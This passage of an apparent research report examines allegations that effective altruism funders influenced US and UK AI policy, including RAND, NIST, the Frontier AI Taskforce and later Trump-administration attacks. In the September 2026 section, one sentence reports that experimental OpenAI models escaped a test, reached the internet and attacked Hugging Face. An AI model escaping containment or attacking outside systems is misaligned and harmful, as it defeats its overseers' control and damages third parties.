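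The order's cluster threshold was also looser. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. The threshold was therefore equivalent to about 100,000 of these chips, ten times the number Alstott had suggested.

### What the match shows

A match between a proposal and the order is better evidence of influence when the proposal is unusual. The most suggestive match is therefore the figure of 10²⁶, which Alstott and the order both use. But someone else could have arrived at it independently. Alstott described 10²⁶ as several times the computation used to train any existing system, and there were few other round numbers to choose from for a rule meant to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones.

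Several of the other measures had earlier sources. The rules for foreign cloud customers build on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Biden's order directed officials to draw on existing government guidance on gene synthesis. Sella Nevo, the director of RAND's Meselson Center, told VentureBeat that the White House had included the protection of model weights in the voluntary commitments it obtained from AI companies months before RAND's report on the subject.

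Alternatively, the ideas may have come from the White House. Much of the order may already have been drafted six weeks before the signing, and Alstott may have recommended things he knew the White House was considering. But he noted that his testimony built on testimony Matheny had given earlier in 2023. Comparing the dates of that testimony and of the first White House drafts would help show which came first.

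The differences are also hard to interpret. Section 4 lacks the independent assessment one would expect if RAND had been free to write it as it liked. But an executive order can only use powers the president already has, and RAND's staff may have drafted something weaker because they thought it was all the White House could lawfully do.

The best evidence that RAND had some influence is its own admission that it made recommendations, which it presents as routine. According to DailyAI, RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday said that the organization exists to do research and share it with policymakers. Nevo complained of the POLITICO article's "conspiratorial tone" and said that the Meselson Center had neither worked on the order nor known about it, though he thought its research might have had an indirect effect on parts unrelated to security. In September 2025, responding to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden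 appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*, RAND said that Matheny had played no role in the order and that its researchers had supplied expertise on request.

That is compatible with Matheny's reported statement in 2023, since RAND could have helped without its president taking part. It would also reduce the concern about his position at Anthropic. But "expertise on request" could mean anything from a phone call to several pages of draft text. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order. Comparing the drafts RAND sent with the White House's versions before and after would provide better evidence than either side's description.

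### The House Science Committee's letter

Six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, raised a different concern in the same week as POLITICO's article. On 14 December 2023 they wrote to NIST's director about how the new institute would fund outside research. Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists them as the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas; its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren; and the leaders of two subcommittees.

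The House lawmakers complained mainly about the quality of the science. According to Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), they wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by expert criticism, and that researchers in the field disagreed about basic definitions. They also asked for a staff briefing on how NIST would award its grants.

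The letter did not name RAND, but DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) pointed out that the letter linked to a RAND study of whether AI could help someone plan a biological attack. The link was there to illustrate the letter's complaint about speculative claims, secrecy and research that others could not reproduce. In March 2024 VentureBeat, again relaying POLITICO, connected the letter to a possible grant from the institute to RAND, for which NIST had announced no competition.

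A RAND study that other scientists could not repeat would be a poor basis for policy even if Open Philanthropy had never funded RAND. Researchers can fix this problem by publishing their methods and submitting the work for review. In national security, some secrecy may be unavoidable, since a full account of how a model helped to plan an attack could itself help an attacker.

The signers wanted the institute to have more money. Two of them led a request for an extra $10 million in February 2024, and Lofgren joined it (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

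Outside grants did not remain one of their main concerns either. Later that year, NIST (2024) gave the committee written answers to questions from Lucas, Lofgren and Foushee. Lucas asked why the institute needed so much money and why it had taken so long to publish its plans. Foushee asked about cuts to forensic science grants. None of the three asked about RAND. The briefing may have satisfied them. There was also less grant money to dispute, because Congress had cut NIST's research account by $33 million and the agency planned to take $12.3 million of that from grants and similar awards.

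### Paul Christiano's appointment

NIST told the committee that the institute would start by testing the most advanced models before their release. Christiano was one of the few people with experience of this. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. This method became a standard way to train chatbots. He later started a project, which became METR, to test frontier models independently of their developers. He also advised the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce.

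VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment. They allegedly feared that his links to EA and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. The report also included a complaint that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had ordered the appointment and that officials had rushed it through without telling staff.

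All of this came from "at least two sources with direct knowledge", whom VentureBeat did not name. It did not say whether they worked at NIST, or how many people had threatened to leave and who those people were. Anonymity is reasonable for civil servants who criticise a cabinet secretary's choice, but two sources are weak evidence of a staff "revolt". Within about a week, The Daily Beast described "a mutiny brewing" at the agency, with VentureBeat's article as its source. Ars Technica was more careful. Its passage quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* calls the opposition a rumour and makes clear that the sources were anonymous.

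The only critic VentureBeat quoted by name, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, was fairly sympathetic to the appointment. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that Biden's order had assigned to NIST. But he understood why scientists who specialise in careful measurement might be uneasy about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks", and he wanted Raimondo to reconsider the appointment if it would drive out NIST's best people.

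Much of the coverage focused on Christiano's estimate of the risk from AI. Ars Technica, as quoted on Slashdot, wrote that he was known for predicting a 50% chance that AI development "could end in 'doom'". The Daily Beast reported this as a 50/50 chance of AI "wiping out humanity". These predictions differ because people who make such estimates often count futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them as "doom". Under either reading, the figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check the way NIST checks a measurement.

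Unlike the Horizon fellows, Christiano had a government salary, and the objection was to his beliefs. Someone who expects disaster might design tests that raise false alarms, or might look harder for dangers that others would miss. Outsiders could judge which had happened by examining the tests, if the institute published enough detail.

Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety on 16 April 2024, and officials defended the new leadership team as "the best in their fields". She also made Rob Reich a senior adviser and gave three other people leadership posts, according to the announcement reposted in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Phib, 2024).

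### What happened to the order and the institute

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. The institute survived, but its purpose changed. In February, Fortune (2025) warned that planned layoffs might destroy it because most of its staff were recent hires on probation. In March, NIST rewrote the agreement for researchers who worked with the institute. According to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected and asked researchers to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged work on discriminatory behaviour by models, so the change was a setback for people worried about present harms as well as those worried about catastrophe. In June, the Commerce Department renamed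 the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Some of the ideas in Biden's order returned a year later. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier version asked for 90 days, until industry complained, and that the final one forbids agencies to require licences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The Trump administration, which is not sympathetic to effective altruism, had its own reasons for wanting to see powerful models early. That makes it harder to argue that only RAND's influence could explain section 4 of the 2023 order, though it does not show who wrote that section.

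## What was alleged about the British taskforce and the institute that followed it?

In October 2023 The Citizens, a British journalism nonprofit, published an investigation of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government had created earlier that year to study the most capable AI models. The Citizens called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and described several members as adherents of effective altruism. It pointed to investments, research grants and personal connections. Unlike POLITICO, which made a similar accusation about Washington the same month, The Citizens did not allege that donors were paying advisers' salaries.

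### A start-up inside government

In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million to what it first called the Foundation Model Taskforce. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written a yearly report on the state of AI since 2018. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers promised him the same freedom to act quickly that the Vaccine Taskforce had during the pandemic.

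The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which employed one specialist in the most advanced models when Hogarth arrived. By September he had ten, although AI companies were offering such people ten times what the government could pay. He gave these figures to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that AI companies had been "marking their own homework" on safety and that the state needed its own experts to check it.

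In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name, a seven-member advisory board and its first outside partners. Seven weeks later Sunak said a permanent AI Safety Institute would take over its work. Donelan (2023), the technology secretary, wrote in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the institute would study the most advanced systems and supply evidence to policymakers. It would not be a regulator or decide what the rules should be. Hogarth stayed on as chair.

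### Four people, four kinds of tie

The findings appeared in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, and The Citizens also released a longer version that itemised some of the grants. Both discuss four people, and both move freely between a person's business interests, funding, acquaintances and beliefs. Sorting the evidence by type makes it easier to judge:

| | Commercial tie | Money from an EA funder | Personal association | Stated support for EA |
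|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | DeepMind's founders invested in his company | None reported | Praised one of those founders; chaired an agency that Dominic Cummings conceived | None quoted |
| Yoshua Bengio | Google funded his institute; he advised a software company | $2.4 million to his institute | Taught Krueger | None quoted |
| David Krueger | None reported | About $2.3 million | Mentored for an EA careers organisation | None quoted |
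| Paul Christiano | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; any remaining stake unknown | Grants to his research centre; $5 million to a nonprofit he helped direct | Advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its director | Yes, in his own writing |

Clifford was vice-chair of the advisory board and the prime minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted that November. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start technology businesses and invests in them. According to The Citizens, the company raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of the founders of Google-owned DeepMind. Both had also invested in 2017. These investments were a real commercial tie, and Clifford still had an interest in the company's success while on sabbatical from it.

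The Citizens went further and called Clifford "deep in Google money". Its evidence shows that two people connected with DeepMind invested alongside others, but it doesn't say how much either invested. It also cited a legal claim over DeepMind's use of 1.6 million people's data, which a judge had thrown out and in which Clifford had no reported part. Nothing in the entry on him concerns effective altruism.

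Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and founded the research institute Mila. Google gave Mila $10 million in grants between 2016 and 2022, but The Citizens did not report that any of this reached Bengio himself. Only the longer version of its account mentions a more personal interest. Bengio co-founded Element AI, which the American software company ServiceNow bought in 2020 for $230 million. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio, who remained a research adviser. ServiceNow also works for several British government departments, so Bengio would have had good reason to stay out of any decision about buying its software. But the taskforce's job was to test models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Citizens did not identify a decision that would have affected ServiceNow.

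Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, had much closer financial ties to EA. The Citizens listed five grants: two from Open Philanthropy totalling $1.25 million, one of $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, and one of $10,000 from the EA Foundation Fund. Krueger had also worked as a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation.

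From this The Citizens concluded that Krueger was "a very prominent figure in the effective altruism movement". Neither version quotes him about it. Byline Times wrote that a further Open Philanthropy grant, $2.4 million that Krueger had helped to obtain for Mila, "points to a much deeper affiliation". This treats a grant as proof of belief. By the same reasoning Bengio would also be an effective altruist, since the money went to his institute, but The Citizens did not call him one.

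A grant is better evidence of what the funder wanted than of what the recipient believed. Krueger led a group working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and Open Philanthropy wanted more research on risks from advanced AI. Someone who cared about alignment but had no interest in EA's views on charity could have taken the same money. The mentoring suggests more sympathy with the movement, though academics often give career advice in their own field.

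Byline Times also wrote that Krueger had "personally received" about $2.3 million. Research grants of that size usually pay for students, staff and computing, and the funders' records would show whether the money went to him or to a university. In either case, financial dependence would be a fair worry, because a researcher whose group relies on a few like-minded funders has a reason to keep their good opinion, whatever he thinks of their philosophy.

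Only the case against Christiano has evidence of all four kinds. He had written in support of effective altruism on the movement's websites and his own blogs. When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, he worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens linked to Open Philanthropy's own relationship disclosures for that grant, so the funder does not seem to have hidden the connection. The episode raises more questions about how Open Philanthropy spent its money, six years before the taskforce existed, than about Christiano's advice to the British government.

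Christiano also sat on the board of Ought, a nonprofit that received $5 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fund in 2022. Byline Times quoted a writer who thought anyone who took such money should return it. That may be right, but it has little to do with how Britain should test AI models.

Christiano's link to one of the taskforce's partners is more relevant. He had co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, was to work closely with the taskforce on assessing risks before the summit. The taskforce's progress report announced both this partnership and Christiano's seat on the advisory board. It did not say whether the taskforce would pay ARC Evals or whether the board had helped choose the partners. If Christiano had a say in that choice, he had a conflict of interest regardless of any ties to effective altruism.

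### What the department disclosed

The taskforce said in September 2023 that all appointments would comply with "the normal DSIT conflicts of interest policy". It added that the usual business appointment rules, which cover the jobs people take after leaving government, would apply when appointees' terms ended. Byline Times asked DSIT what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The department answered neither question and did not respond to a general request for comment.

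The policy rests on a code of conduct for board members of public bodies. Appointees must declare any private interest, financial or otherwise, that conflicts or might seem to conflict with their public duties, including the interests of close relatives. The permanent secretary, who is the department's most senior civil servant, then agrees with the appointee how to handle each interest. The usual remedies are selling shares and staying out of particular decisions (recusal).

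On 19 October 2023 the permanent secretary, Munby (2023), told the Lords committee that she and Hogarth had reviewed his holdings in detail and were "putting in place appropriate mitigations for each one". The two had signed a statement of the measures, but she declined to publish it because it was commercially sensitive. A month earlier Hogarth had told the same committee that he welcomed scrutiny but thought companies' handling of the share sales was a reason to wait until the sales were complete.

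The public first saw the details on 18 October 2024, 16 months after Hogarth's appointment, when DSIT published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024). The document lists four companies within the taskforce's scope in which he had invested: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in three of them at their June 2023 value, so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. He continued to work for Plural, where he agreed to stay out of decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

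These were more direct financial conflicts than any The Citizens found in its four profiles. The government had said in June that Hogarth would sell holdings in companies that built foundation models, yet The Citizens mentioned him mainly to ask why the government had not published the same assurances about everyone else. The question was reasonable, because Munby wrote that the same procedures applied to all appointments but described only those for Hogarth.

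DSIT published Clifford's declaration only after a freedom of information request. According to the department's *Response* (2024), it received the request on 12 September 2024 and put the declaration online when it replied four weeks later. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, as updated in February 2025, lists about 45 direct and indirect shareholdings, several of them relevant to the taskforce. Clifford had invested in Plural Platform, apparently Hogarth's venture fund, and in Phasecraft, a company that Hogarth chaired. He had also owned shares in Faculty, an AI company that had partnered with the taskforce by the end of October 2023. The declaration does not date these investments, so he may have made some of them after the taskforce ended.

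The same document records that a relative of Clifford's was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research organisation, and had been seconded to DSIT. This is a closer personal link to AI policy research than anything The Citizens reported about him, but it doesn't show what Clifford himself believes.

Clifford agreed to much stricter terms in January 2025, when he became the prime minister's AI adviser. He could not make new investments in AI companies during the appointment, had to stay out of public purchasing decisions, and had to try to sell his Faculty shares within six months, which he did by late February. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* reported that the published register still omitted some of his interests, including a role at an AI investment fund. DSIT replied that he had "declared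 all relevant outside interests with the department in full", but did not explain why it had not published them all. Ian Blackford, a member of the official committee on standards in public life, criticised that decision.

Neither man's register mentions a philosophical commitment. Clifford's 2025 terms required him to stay out of a matter if a non-financial interest "might suggest a danger of bias". Read broadly, that could include membership of a movement with strong views on AI. The published examples are relatives, trusteeships and unpaid directorships, so officials seem to have read the rule more narrowly. British advisers, like congressional fellows, therefore work under a rule that clearly covers shares but leaves it unclear whether convictions count.

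### Who else served

The Citizens profiled three of the seven members of the advisory board. The other four were:

- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capitalist
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges

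No one in the investigation connected any of these four with EA, so Christiano is the only one of the seven whom the evidence shows to be a supporter. Krueger was not on the board, but the taskforce said he would help plan its research in the run-up to the summit. The investigation did not name the research director, Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford.

The board's composition suggests that the taskforce's priorities also reflected the concerns of intelligence officials, who would have worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons without prompting from effective altruists. Hogarth told the Lords committee that he had put those two threats first because people were warning of serious increases in some national security risks.

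Still, counting board members probably understates the influence of the specialists. Researchers designed the tests for language models, and board members such as the head of GCHQ were unlikely to take part. Some of the researchers had come from DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from small AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The outside partners also had influence. They included ARC Evals, which worked on catastrophic risks, and a RAND team with Jeff Alstott, whose proposals to the Senate resembled parts of Biden's executive order. Both ARC and RAND had money from EA funders. People worried about catastrophe were more concentrated among the staff and partners than on the board.

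Even at the taskforce, the evidence was mixed. A second progress report from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 30 October, brought the number of partners to 11, including Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to help test models for social effects. The report also announced the senior recruits Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of very advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had run Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics and was to work on harms to society. The review panel for the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit, included Bengio and Christiano but also Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting many predictions about AI.

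In September, Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, objected that the board had no ethicist and no one from civil society. Hogarth replied that the taskforce was 11 weeks old and would appoint more people, and he named Stokes-Lampard as someone who could speak for patients. Harding was not persuaded that a team of AI researchers could build good safeguards alone. Her objection is easier to check than The Citizens' because it requires only the list of members and does not depend on who funded them.

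### Hiring from a small field

The British state paid the taskforce's researchers and ministers appointed its senior advisers, whereas in Washington donors paid for advisers whom Congress could not or would not fund. If EA money influenced the taskforce, it did so mostly earlier, through grants that built up a small group of researchers who specialised in risks from advanced AI. By 2023, a government hiring such specialists quickly was likely to hire some whom those grants had supported.

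The size of the field depends on the job. Hogarth wanted people who could find dangerous abilities in the largest models, and few people outside AI companies and a handful of nonprofits had done that. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the Lords committee that talk of missing expertise made him "a little annoyed", because he had worked with the government for seven years. He thought that existing research programmes had received too little attention. Lawrence's own chair was named after DeepMind, which suggests that British experts with no link to a large AI company would have been hard to find.

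The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the problem arose because Britain lacked strong government institutions for planning technology policy and so came to depend on "ministerial whim" and industry expertise. That would explain why Sunak turned to investors and company researchers even if no donors had campaigned for it.

Two features of the British arrangement complicate the contrast. First, some staff were seconded, meaning that an outside body lent them to a department. Clifford's relative came to DSIT this way, as did the co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project. A secondment looks much like an American fellowship if the home organisation keeps paying the salary, but the published documents do not show who paid. Second, Hogarth and, later, Clifford worked unpaid. This saved public money and freed them from any donor, but it also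 meant that they kept their outside work and investments, the source of most of their conflicts of interest.

The Citizens asked why the government had not chosen "other researchers and experts with a different outlook". Records of the people Hogarth and ministers considered and turned down would be better evidence on that question than the finances of the people they picked. If they had passed over many qualified sceptics, that would support the charge of a closed circle. It would look more like an ordinary hiring problem if most of the sceptics had declined because of the pay.

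### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's later career revived the complaint about commercial ties. He led the review that produced the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan in 2024 and spent part of 2025 as Keir Starmer's unpaid AI adviser. Since 2022 he had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would be its managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

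Officials had known since 31 July. The science minister, McDonald (2026), later wrote that they had assessed the conflict and agreed safeguards in August. Under these, Clifford was to stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and not use anything he learned at ARIA to help the company. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in its *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that holding both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". Two days later, less than a week after the plan became public, Clifford decided to leave ARIA.

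*The Guardian* reported that senior MPs had forced Clifford out, while he presented leaving as his own decision. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the known facts fit either account. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, asked the government to publish its assessment of the conflict. McDonald summarised the safeguards in his reply to Onwurah and let Clifford stay as interim chair until 6 November, during which time ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic. He also asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process.

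Tom Darling, a campaigner for tighter rules on AI companies, made the sharpest criticism in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*. He argued that ARIA's chair could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy, and said Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups that year. He also noted that Sunak now worked with Anthropic. He wanted a legal waiting period before policymakers can join firms affected by their policies.

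The move strengthens the general case for such a rule, but it lends much less support to The Citizens' specific 2023 charge, which concerned Clifford's ties to the founders of DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors. A job he took in 2026 also doesn't show what he wanted three years earlier, unless evidence emerges that he was already considering working for an AI company.

His seat on the safety institute's advisory board may matter more than his post at ARIA, because the institute tests Anthropic's models. DSIT's register still listed him as a member in February 2025. The letters between MPs and McDonald were about ARIA and did not mention whether he had since left the board.

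## How did politicians in Washington use the charges?

Opponents of AI regulation used the press reports to argue against the rules themselves. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz used them to attack Biden's executive order. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made a much broader charge against AI safety groups. In September 2026 administration officials attacked effective altruism by name while senators were negotiating a safety bill. It is much harder to show that the charge changed any decision. The bill stalled, but it was already in trouble. The most promising lead is one person's account of draft rules for the organisations that test AI models.

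### Cruz adds censorship

Cruz wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, on 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he cited POLITICO's reporting on RAND's drafts, Open Philanthropy's gifts and Open Philanthropy's funding of Horizon. He also pointed out that Matheny sat on the board of Horizon, which had placed fellows at RAND.

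Cruz mentioned effective altruism only in passing and wrote mainly about censorship. He wrote that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove posts it disliked and now wanted to control AI early enough to decide what Americans could see. He linked these claims through RAND, which the Department of Homeland Security had hired in 2021 and 2022 to research misinformation. A RAND paper from April 2024 suggested that the government could set basic requirements for moderating what AI systems produce. Cruz called NIST's safety standards "woke". He also tied the order to Kamala Harris, by then the Democratic presidential candidate, and called her the "AI Czar".

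The contracts show that RAND studied misinformation, which is very different from censoring anyone, and neither contract was for work on the order. Section 4 of the order gives the theory little support, since its provision most relevant to speech was an instruction to study ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content. Cruz took his opening quotation, about a "widespread censorship campaign", from a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*. The people alleging censorship lost that case in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that they had no standing to sue.

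Conservative writers had already linked effective altruism to AI censorship. In April 2024 The Federalist's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* called Paul Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute part of a wider "infiltration" of government by effective altruists. It argued that they were holding together a coalition of left-wing groups that wanted to censor AI. One of its main examples was a draft bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that the article linked to Open Philanthropy. The bill would have let a new agency seize model weights and halt AI development in an emergency. The article conceded that the bill was unlikely to pass.

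Cruz gave RAND two weeks to reply. He asked for details of its work on the order, the names of people RAND had hired from the federal government since Biden signed it, and a list of every federal grant or contract since January 2021 that related to misinformation or AI. He also asked which staff had received money from another organisation for their work at RAND, the only request that dealt directly with outside pay.

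His party was in the minority, so he could not force RAND to answer on his own. He gained much more leverage when he became the committee's chairman in 2025. RAND's brief statement to Fox News that September covered a small part of what he had asked. If RAND sent the committee a written reply, it should contain far more detail.

Cruz's letter is unlikely to have been the reason Trump revoked the order four months later. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, two months before Cruz wrote, so he was supplying arguments for a decision his party had already made.

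### A complaint from the left

Some critics on the left thought effective altruists had made American policy too aggressive. In *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, the socialist magazine Jacobin accused think tanks close to the movement of using their access to the Biden White House to promote hostility towards China. Its main example was the restrictions on semiconductor exports that Biden imposed in October 2022. Jacobin saw "every indication" that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded, had directed them. Senior officials in a position to shape the controls had come from the centre and had earlier argued for using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

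Like the case against RAND, this one rests on shared backgrounds and on a match between what people had proposed and what the government did. It is stronger in one respect, because these people had the authority of office, which an outside adviser lacks. But the donor's part is less clear, since the White House may have appointed them because it already wanted to limit China's access to chips.

Jacobin's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the one Trump's officials made later. Scribner reports that the administration thinks the movement's view of AI safety would put America at risk of falling behind China. Each side could be right about a different policy, because export controls slow Chinese companies and safety rules might slow American ones. But if "effective altruism" is the name for both dangers, the term is unclear unless the speaker says which policy they mean.

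In 2026, left-wing magazines again criticised the movement without taking Trump's side. Futrelle (2026) argued in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, in *The Nation*, that the movement's excesses were far worse than the gloom about AI that Trump complained of. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, in *The New Republic*, that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. An administration that wants to leave AI companies alone would find it awkward to use that argument.

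### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", argued that Americans distrusted AI because rich effective altruists had paid to frighten them. He called the donors and the groups they funded the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) described Sacks's evidence in the *Fortune* article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

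Part of it came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of the groups' money to a few donors: Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. She estimated that they had given more than $1 billion in total, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. She concluded that the movement was run from the top and had no grassroots.

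Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed the difference on "propaganda money".

Weiss-Blatt's total does not support that description by itself. *Fortune* described the billion dollars as money for studying or reducing the risk of extinction, and some of that work is technical research at universities and AI companies. To support his description, Sacks would need to know how much went to lobbying, advertising and the press. Bankman-Fried's giving had ended three years earlier, when FTX collapsed. The poll compares two countries that differ in many ways besides how much American philanthropists spend.

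The charges had also become much broader. POLITICO's 2023 report was about particular offices, while Sacks was describing a climate of opinion, and almost any group that shared a donor with another could count as part of the alleged scheme.

Open Philanthropy replied that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told *Fortune* that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed. This does not refute Weiss-Blatt, since hundreds of groups can rely on a few funders without taking orders from them. Adelstein's better answer to Sacks was that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. If he is right, money spent on warnings about extinction probably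 did not cause most of the distrust.

Sacks had interests of his own. He had founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and was close to other technology investors, many of whom would gain from lighter regulation. Anyone who discounts the safety groups' warnings because of their donors would have to discount some of Sacks's argument too.

### September 2026

The political attacks of September 2026 followed a summer of alarm about AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had escaped from a test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic then went public with their fears about AI. On Saturday 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him.

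Trump answered on the Monday with six social media posts. According to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax "even wilder" than the investigations into his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and asked why AI companies would want regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

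Cruz had argued almost the opposite in 2024, when he said that Biden's order would "protect powerful and established AI companies". Regulation might have either effect, depending on how Congress or an agency wrote it, but the two men used incompatible predictions to oppose it.

Trump's subordinates made the argument about philosophy. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks repeated his argument about the doomer complex. Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" that he said was meant to force the military into submission. Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic had begun earlier in the year over the limits it placed on military use of its models, so his grievance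 did not depend on effective altruism.

Conservative media returned to the donors at the same time. In the Fox News article *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) relayed critics' claims of a coordinated campaign and reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion programme on AI. By 17 September, the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

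The fullest statement of the new charge was a memo that began circulating in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, found that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House had written it. The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and of building "the AI-doom pipeline". The memo also raised abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, though it did not directly tie Amodei to any of them. The passages that Curi and Caputo quote give conservatives many reasons to dislike effective altruists, but they don't show why anyone should think advanced AI is safe.

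The memo placed Amodei among the movement's founders and said his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, also helped build it. This greatly exaggerates their role, since Toby Ord and William MacAskill started the movement. Neither sibling identifies as an effective altruist, but they and Anthropic do have ties to the movement. Daniela Amodei's husband is Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, and Scribner notes that *Time* magazine found deep links to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

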